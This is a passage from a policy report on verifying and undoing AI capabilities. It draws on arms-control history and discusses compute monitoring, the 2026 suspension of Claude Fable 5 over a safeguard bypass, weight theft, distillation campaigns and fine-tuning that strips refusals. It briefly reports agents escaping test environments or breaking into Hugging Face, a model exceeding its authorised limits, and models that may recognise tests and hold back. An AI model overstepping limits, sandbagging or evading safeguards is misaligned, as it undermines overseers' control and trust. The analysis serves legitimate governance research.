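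More intrusive inspections would have made an empty search more convincing, but Saddam had reason to fear them. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The Special Security Office, whose job was to conceal the weapons programmes, also protected him from assassination. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors almost exclusively at sites tied to Saddam's security, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

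Inspectors left Iraq in 1998 and returned in November 2002. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Their leader, Hans Blix, said the remaining work would take months, but the United States invaded that month. An American-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then established that the weapons did not exist. Coe and Vaynman infer that inspectors could have proved this with enough access. That is true in principle, but the Survey Group could search freely because the country was occupied, and no government still in power would accept such access.

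Coe and Vaynman also think Iraq would have accepted even the most intrusive inspections, and so avoided the war, if the inspections had not endangered the regime. This seems too strong, because Saddam had another reason to refuse. He could reasonably doubt that the United States would ever lift sanctions while he was in power, whatever inspectors found.

### A treaty with no inspectors

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, but expanded its biological weapons programme at about the same time. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other medical products. Its tens of thousands of employees used laboratories and fermenters like those of an ordinary drug company, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect its sites.

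One sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Two years later the United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins to communist forces in Southeast Asia. That charge was probably false, according to *The Irreversibility Paradox*, and the American government still knew very little about the real programme.

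Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described its work. When British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991, their hosts still insisted that the work was defensive. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the offensive programme had existed. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to submit annual reports on subjects such as their biodefence laboratories, but even in 2022, a record year, only 98 of 185 did so.

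### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman's general theory is that such checks are hard to agree on because a deal has to make cheating visible enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the other side would rather exploit the information than keep the deal.

The need for transparency can be written as an inequality. Let *λ* be the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and *τ* the chance that monitors catch it if it hasn't yet succeeded. The deal is worth up to *S* to a country that complies, and the country loses this if its cheating comes to light. A working weapon would gain it *G*, and each attempt costs *k*. Leaving out the discount for future gains, cheating doesn't pay if

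[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, which includes the chance that the programme succeeds, because a successful programme becomes known too. If *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1, and the effort has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitors need at least a 22% chance of catching it. If faster technology doubles the chance of success to 20%, they need at least a 62.5% chance of catching it.

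How much the inspected country can safely reveal also sets an upper limit on *τ*. A deal is possible only if the monitoring one side needs is below the other's limit. In Iraq, the United States needed very close monitoring, but Saddam could safely allow very little.

Negotiators can sometimes raise that limit. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited access. At one Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

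South Africa fits the theory well. By 1991 it faced no enemy likely to exploit a visit to an enrichment plant, so it risked little by being open. The Biological Weapons Convention fits less well. The theory predicts that countries won't make a deal if they need inspections and can't accept them, yet they signed this one. Perhaps they didn't expect to lose much if others cheated, since they placed little value on germ weapons at the time. The theory does explain why the Soviet Union could cheat for so long.

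### When weapons look like everything else

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add an explanation based on two features of the technology: how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and businesses use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and a close look exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. They sort 24 technologies by these features, some more than once because they changed over time.

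| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: verification posed few problems | Warships and aircraft: states relied on spying or restricted inspections |
| **Military and civilian uses look alike** | Nuclear technology: states needed intrusive inspections but could tolerate them | Biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons, drones, space technology since 1970: almost no agreements, and none with adequate checks |

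Space technology moved into the bottom-right corner, which they call a "dead zone". In the 1960s, satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually tell what each was for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union asked for the Space Shuttle to count as a banned anti-satellite weapon. The Americans refused but struggled to show that they wouldn't use it as one. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times.

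The Soviet biological programme belongs in the dead zone, since a fermenter can make beer, a vaccine or anthrax. South Africa's nuclear programme also fits the theory, because inspectors in an enrichment plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. Iraq's nuclear programme used the same niche technology, but its inspections went very differently because the people who hid the weapons programmes also guarded the ruler. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains this case better.

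Only five technologies fall in the classification's dead zone, and one of them is motor vehicles, which governments would have had little desire to restrict even if inspections had been easy. The pattern may therefore partly reflect how useful these technologies are, as well as how hard they are to check.

Vaynman and Volpe are very pessimistic about verification for AI. They expect military AI to look like civilian AI, and both to be embedded in almost everything, so inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of the systems that governments and companies most want to protect. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead, because other states can see the effects. They acknowledge that, under this approach, nobody can respond until the damage is done.

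### Could a capability be forgotten?

Inspectors would have an easier job if the knowledge needed to build a weapon disappeared. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that this could happen with nuclear weapons. Designing one takes *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. Weapon designers told them that computer models were only approximations, and that learning when to trust the models took years. If governments stopped designing and testing nuclear weapons and the last designers died, a later generation would have to reinvent much of the craft.

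The early history of the bomb supports them. Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed about four years after the war to test their own. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, took longer to build its own bomb than the project had taken. In the 2000s, even the United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified warhead material, because it had kept poor records and many of the people who knew how had left.

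But the Americans did relearn it, within a few years. The argument is also weaker for simple designs. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without first testing that type of bomb, and South Africa chose a similar design. "Uninvented" would probably mean that a government needed years rather than months to build a bomb again. That delay would still be valuable if inspectors were watching.

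The loss of tacit knowledge doesn't remove the capability from model weights that already exist. Developers needed skill to produce the weights, but running them takes very little of that skill. The weights also stay usable as long as someone keeps a copy and a compatible computer, so waiting a generation would achieve nothing. A novice's lack of tacit knowledge may still prevent some misuse, since a model can't grow cells for someone without the manual skill to do it.

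The argument applies better to the training of new models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) estimates that tens of thousands of people are able to contribute to advanced AI research. Scher also guesses that criminalising this research would reduce the effort that goes into it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, though he calls this speculative. Practitioners' skills would then fade, and they would train few successors.

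This skill may not fade, because researchers have published many of their methods and many improvements are small ideas that are easy to pass on. AI systems also increasingly do the research themselves. Once a model can run experiments and interpret the results well, its weights contain part of the researchers' tacit knowledge, which can then outlast the researchers. Governments that want the skill to fade would have to stop the work before models reach that point.

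### What inspectors could see

Training a leading model is hard to hide because the chips need a lot of electricity and cooling and usually fill large buildings that satellites can see. Since few companies make these chips, inspectors could also compare the number a country declares with the number manufacturers sold to it.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe, but considers only training on large numbers of specialised chips, while they consider AI as a whole. Inspectors would track these chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, and would use mechanisms built into the chips to check how owners used them. Baker argues that the costs and security risks of verification could be reduced to levels that states have accepted in nuclear arms control, if engineers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing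 their owners' data.

The nuclear record partly supports this optimism. Baker finds no known major failures in the strongest verification systems, though few countries seriously tried to beat them. In earlier versions, the IAEA concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Governments gave it more power after learning in 1991 how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Baker concludes that a weak system for AI would be worth having, because all the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones.

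Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through a demanding example in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain amount of computing power and let a joint body monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that they couldn't secretly alter. The joint body would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. Both countries would keep developing AI, but each would get warning of what the other was doing.

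Daley applies Coe and Vaynman's problem to data centres. The same data centre may be training a commercial product and analysing intelligence. Records of its chip use could reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power, and they would reveal more every year as AI analysis improved. A worried government would therefore share less, leaving its rival less certain and more likely to demand further access. Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", so that it shows whether a country is complying and reveals almost nothing else. The missile sensor of 1987 did this for one factory gate, but it is still conjecture that anyone could do it for a data centre against a hostile government.

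Even good monitoring leaves some doubt, and politicians decide how much is acceptable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Scientists had not derived either number. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests, the kind inspectors would have had to check. Opponents of an AI agreement could similarly treat every imaginable way to cheat as a reason to reject it.

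A limit on computing power would also go out of date. Even at the slowest rate of progress estimated earlier, a model that needs ten times the limit today would need less than the limit in about two years. Some gains also come after training, when developers let a model spend longer on each answer. Monitoring large training runs is still a sensible place to start, but it should be treated as a warning system, and someone would have to keep updating the limit.

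### Watching the research as well

Limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve, so some proposals would also restrict research. Scher lists 28 measures for checking compliance, a few of which mainly prevent violations rather than detect them. He has doubts about enforcing a halt, and they deserve particular attention because he favours one.

For companies that declare themselves, Scher favours automated checks. An AI system could read a laboratory's code and report only whether it contains forbidden work, so that human inspectors never see the rest. Inspectors would need to know that the system had read all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also check training runs on large, monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods, which would catch a secret team that had invented a new method and needed a big data centre to use it.

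Scher concedes that a secret data centre is the hardest problem. He cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need more chips and become easier to find, though it could make a good deal of progress first.

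For secret projects, Scher relies most on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. He suggests asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010. Insiders have exposed secret weapons work before. Saddam's son-in-law revealed work in Iraq that inspectors had missed, and Pasechnik and Chang Hsien-yi exposed programs in the Soviet Union and Taiwan. But whistleblowers may become rarer as AI takes over more of the research, because a project with a dozen employees has far fewer people who might talk than Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, did.

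Scher warns that governments could use some of these measures for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A rule that lets officials read researchers' messages and search their homes would be dangerous in many countries, even if it improved AI safety. He is uncertain how easily countries could verify such restrictions.

### What nobody can confirm

Monitoring works on activities that need a lot of equipment over a period of time, but copying a file doesn't. An inspector who watches someone delete one copy can't tell whether another is on a drive in a desk. Inspectors in South Africa could estimate how much uranium a plant could have produced from the amount of feed it used, but copying a file uses up nothing they could measure. If inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after the developer has copied the model, the agreement has failed at the most important moment,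 and Daley wants checks while training is still under way.

Even inspectors who have the only copy of a model would struggle to show that a dangerous capability is gone. If the model helps with a cyberattack in a test, it has the capability. When it doesn't help, the model may lack the ability, the testers may have prompted it poorly, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Further training might also bring the ability out. Scher acknowledges that nobody can yet put an upper limit on what a model can do, and that current techniques for making models "unlearn" a skill are not robust. A developer that says it has removed a dangerous capability is in something like Iraq's position, because how convincing an unsuccessful search is depends on how likely the searchers were to find what was there, and nobody knows that likelihood for AI models.

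## Hosted models: what can be withdrawn and how it leaks

One company normally controls a hosted model, and everyone else only pays for access. A government that wants the model withdrawn therefore knows whom to approach. In June 2026 the American government sought a withdrawal this way, and two of the most capable models then on sale were withdrawn within hours.

### From release to return

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

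Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday. The company now needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it could not block only foreign nationals. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

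The US government restored access to the models in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent another letter allowing "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in the second half of July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

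Lutnick attached conditions. In a letter that The Indian Express (2026) quotes from Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) details the company's promises to give officials early access to test its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify them quickly of serious bypasses, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help with a voluntary industry standard.

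### A dispute about one bypass

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. Amazon was an unusual informant because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power.

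Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable. He said officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had turned up a few minor software flaws, all already known.

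Anthropic later reported that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, every capability the shutdown removed was still available to attackers elsewhere.

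These tests don't settle the matter, because Anthropic ran them itself and had a great deal at stake. But Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is hard to reconcile with Sacks's account. The government's best defence is that it didn't yet know how broad the bypass was. Fable 5 had Mythos 5's abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic itself expects someone to find a much broader bypass eventually. A short suspension while experts investigated would have been reasonable on those grounds, but eighteen days is harder to justify for a finding that older models could match.

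Anthropic's fix was a new safety classifier. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless programming requests. Anthropic already sets its classifiers to block some probably innocent requests, so that a user who gets slightly past them still hasn't reached anything dangerous.

Nobody had agreed beforehand how bad a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal. Anthropic warned that if any narrow bypass justified one, developers could hardly release new models, since no model has perfect safeguards. It is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale measures how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's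 tests are right.

### Is using a model an export?

Export law covers things that leave a country or pass to foreigners. Fable 5's weights did neither when a customer in Paris typed a question, because they stayed on a server and the customer received only the answer.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without a public rule and tells a single company that it needs a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns sales that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department used these grounds to cover every foreign person in the world.

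Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The government's difficulty is that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out the department itself decided in 2016. Three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, took the same view of software used remotely. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

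The government could reply that access amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. But engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its original code, and the regulations still don't treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests arguing instead that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to build attack software. This seems more promising, but it would justify blocking only those answers, not the whole model, unless the developer's filters don't work. The case would then depend on the facts that Anthropic and the government were disputing.

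No court has ruled on the US export controls on Anthropic's advanced models. Legion, an American maker of software for lawyers that employs Canadian programmers, sued over them on 23 June. *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* (Business Standard) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped the suit after the government lifted the controls. Neither the government nor the next company to receive such a letter will therefore have a ruling to rely on.

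### What made the withdrawal possible

The June order worked because Anthropic controlled the weights, the models ran on central servers, and one government had authority over every company offering them. Customers could also reach the models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but these are American companies too. Anthropic could stop serving the models without visiting customers. Few weapons programmes have been arranged this way. Anthropic also obeyed the order, though it said publicly that the order was wrong. If Sacks's account is accurate, the company had refused an informal request shortly before, so it probably complied because the letter had legal force.

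Checking was easy as well. A customer who tried to use Fable 5 and couldn't was all the inspection that the public shutdown needed.

But the order did not require Anthropic to delete the weights. It restricted foreigners' access, so the company's American employees could presumably have kept using both models, and the company restored Fable 5 the day after getting permission. Users also kept the code and answers they had collected in the first three days. The order was therefore a temporary containment, not a rollback. For a rollback, a government would have to order the company to delete the weights and then find a way to prove that no copy remained.

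The order did nothing about other developers either. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 in mid-June, while Fable 5 was offline. At that month's G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI about the damage if the United States "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". Each shutdown gives foreign customers another reason to choose a model that Washington can't turn off. The National Law Review article reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Their low prices probably explain much of that share.

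Some members of Congress want to give the government a more explicit power. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ted Lieu (a Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (a Republican) introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). A statute could at least settle whether the government has the power and what it must show before using it.

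### Europe's power of recall

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. With ordinary goods, a withdrawal stops further sales and a recall gets back what customers already have. For a hosted model, the two have much the same effect because customers have nothing to send back.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission make requests of a model's provider "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers to reduce the danger, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company could still withdraw a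 model in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). In September, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which adds that the Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself.

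In early November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires. But she said the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also quotes her saying that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

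The European power is clearer in law than the American one, but nobody has tested it and the process looks slow. The Commission sent its first questions nearly four weeks after gaining its powers, and was still asking questions ten weeks later. This process protects against arbitrary decisions better than a letter sent on a Friday evening does, but it would be a poor way to respond to an attack already in progress.

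### What developers have held back

Developers can also choose to withhold all or part of a model from the public, for reasons that range from safety to commercial advantage. It has become hard to tell voluntary decisions from official ones. In June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the White House's request. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* quotes OpenAI as hoping that such a process would not become the long-term default.

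OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but held back some of its functions. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level of cyber danger in its own safety rules. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This keeps most of the product on the market, whereas the June order removed all of it. But it depends entirely on the safeguards, because the public and restricted versions can share the same abilities. AISI's testers had switched safeguards off when Astra completed their hardest cyber range.

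OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and shelved its planned October release. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). By 1 December AISI was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so shelving one version evidently did not stop OpenAI from developing the next. A thief could also, in principle, steal a shelved model as easily as a released one.

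### Theft of weights

None of the measures described so far works on a stolen copy. Neither the developer nor its government can switch it off, and whoever has it can remove the safeguards, as with an open-weight model.

The best-documented leaks of model weights came from people who had been allowed to have a copy, not from break-ins. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the French company Mistral admitted that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Neither model was among the most capable of its time, but both leaks are an argument for limiting how many people can have a copy.

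Thieves have taken secrets other than finished models from leading AI companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work. The New York Times reported that the hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while working with companies in China.

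The lack of a well-known theft offers little reassurance, because a theft can go unnoticed and a developer that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Virkkunen's complaint is also relevant, since a company that sometimes doesn't know what its own agents are doing might also miss a file leaving its network.

A model's size helps defenders because large files take longer to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. If data can leave the servers at 100 megabytes a second, a thief needs less than three hours to copy it. If the company limits the flow to one megabyte a second, the thief needs more than eleven days, and someone may notice. Customers can still use the model under that limit because their questions and its answers are short pieces of text.

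Anthropic described a control of this kind in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), among more than 100 security measures. It aimed these mainly at criminals and other groups without government backing, and did not claim that they would stop a determined state. This gap matters because a state has the most to gain from stealing the weights and has the chips to run many copies. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware. It also sets out five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand the most capable states. It concludes that companies could not yet reach that level and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

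### Distillation

Someone who can't get a hosted model's weights can still distil it by training another model on its replies. They choose questions in the areas they care about and prefer replies that include the reasoning. Before training, they filter out bad replies, for example by running any code to check that it works.

How much a model learns from another model's answers depends on the model being trained. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the small models' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the models had copied ChatGPT's confident style without its knowledge, and they had hardly improved on tasks that the training examples didn't cover well.

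A more recent experiment worked much better. DeepSeek took an open model with 32 billion weights and trained it on 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its own, far larger R1 model. The resulting model scored 72.6% on a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead gave the same starting model extensive practice without R1's solutions, it scored 47%. A capable model can evidently learn a method of reasoning from worked examples. However, DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning, while American developers generally show customers only a summary of their models' reasoning or none of it.

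Distillation works best as a final stage for a developer that already has a strong model. It transfers little outside the areas the questions cover, and it does not copy the hosted model's classifiers, which are separate systems. The hosted model's safeguards also make it harder to collect explicitly dangerous answers. But ordinary programming skill transfers well, and much of the ability to find software flaws comes from that skill.

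American officials and companies have accused Chinese developers of distillation since at least January 2025, when Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. In the most detailed public account, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

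Anthropic competes with these companies and favours stricter export controls, so it has an interest in making this accusation. It could see the questions and answers, but not what the Chinese developers did with them. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens, the 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train its V3 model from scratch. No one could build a leading model from that alone, but 16 million answers is 20 times as many examples as DeepSeek used in its own successful experiment.

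Distillation is hard to stop because each account's use can look ordinary. Spread evenly, the 16 million exchanges across 24,000 accounts come to fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it looks for coordinated patterns across accounts, shares warning signs with other developers and cloud companies, checks some customers' identities more closely, and is working on ways to make answers less useful for training. It keeps customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, and those records could also help against distillation. But Anthropic had already barred customers in China, and the distillers got in through resellers. In June it still could not tell which of its users were foreign.

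Better identity checks would help with both problems but would reduce customers' privacy somewhat. Once a model has been distilled, its developer can close the distiller's accounts but can't take back the answers or whatever another model has learned from them. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so anyone who downloads them also gets anything the models learned from Claude.

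## Open-weight release: what cannot be recalled and what can still be stopped

Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model has a reported 2.8 trillion weights, and ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, lists only three other recent Chinese models with more than two trillion. At one byte per weight, the file still fits on an external hard drive, and an office with a one-gigabit connection can download it in a little over six hours. Once the download finishes, the office no longer needs Moonshot to use the model.

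Suppose new tests showed that K3 was far more dangerous than anyone had thought, and Moonshot and every major government wanted to eliminate it. They would have to find and delete every copy. If there are *n* copies, and searchers have an independent probability *p* of finding and deleting each one, the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ.

Let *p* be 0.99, which is far too high for files on private computers. The probability of eliminating every copy is then 0.94 for six copies, the number of bombs South Africa had. It falls to 0.37 for a hundred copies and 0.00004 for a thousand, the same as in the earlier example of paying holders to delete the file. For a 94% chance of eliminating all thousand copies, the probability of missing any given copy could be no more than about one in 16,000.

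The formula treats the searches as independent, which isn't quite right. One raid on a data centre might remove fifty copies at once, which helps. But the people who most want to keep a copy will hide it best, so the searchers will fail most often with the holders who worry them most. They also don't know *n*, so they can't tell when they have finished. One surviving copy is enough for the spread to start again. If every holder passes the file to one more person each week, a single copy becomes more than a thousand in ten weeks.

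Microsoft had a mild version of this problem in April 2024. Some of its researchers published a family of models called WizardLM-2, then took it down within about a day because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Other users had already copied the models and posted them elsewhere, which the licence on some of the weights allowed anyone to do.

A takedown still has some value because it makes a model harder to find, and many users will settle for another one. But the users it deters don't much care which model they have, and they were probably never the dangerous ones.

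### What happens to the safeguards

Publishing a model's weights removes the protections outside the model, such as classifiers and identity checks, because the new user's computer runs only the weights. The model's trained tendency to refuse is the only protection that remains.

A model's tendency to refuse dangerous questions is fragile because developers create it through a short stage of further training, which changes how the model responds but mostly leaves its knowledge in place. In 2023, Jain and colleagues described the result of such training as a "wrapper" around the original abilities, and found that a little more training on a related task could revive an ability that seemed to have gone.

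Developers have tried to make refusals that withstand further training, with little success. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviews these attempts and concludes that further training can consistently undo the refusals within several hundred steps. Users may also weaken refusals by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that further training on ordinary, harmless examples had this effect on a model.

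The developer of a published model can't repair the copies people have already downloaded, either. When Anthropic fixed the bypass in Claude Fable 5, it changed the software on its own servers and every customer got the new version. Moonshot can post an improved K3, but anyone who prefers the flawed one can keep it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reasonably concludes that existing forms of AI governance are not equipped for models that nobody can recall and whose safeguards users can get round.

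### Leaving the dangerous material out

If users can uncover whatever a model knows, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning dangerous information in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text without material related to biological threats.

They removed it with two filters. The first was a list of technical terms, which another model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. More than 90% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers removed all the rest. In the milder version, they used a second filter in the last phase of training. This was a small language model trained on labelled examples to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology, and it let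 about half of the suspect documents back in. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

To test what the models had learned, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory techniques and biological processes that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous work. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but matched the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then simulated an attack by training the filtered models on biothreat-related text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards had withstood.

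This is probably the most encouraging technical result on open weights, but it has limits. The models were small and not very good. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered one got about half the questions right, and guessing would get a quarter. The result doesn't show whether a model hundreds of times larger would work out the missing facts from the biology that remained. And 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models originally trained on, so a well-funded attacker could train on much more.

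The more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When the researchers supplied the missing facts, as a search tool would, the models used them. Another safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped, but nothing they tried withstood an attack that combined further training with looking up information. Filtering therefore protects best against novices who don't know what to look for, because someone who already has the right papers can give them to the model.

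Later work addresses some of these doubts. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. This is evidence against the worry about larger models, though even their largest was smaller than O'Brien's.

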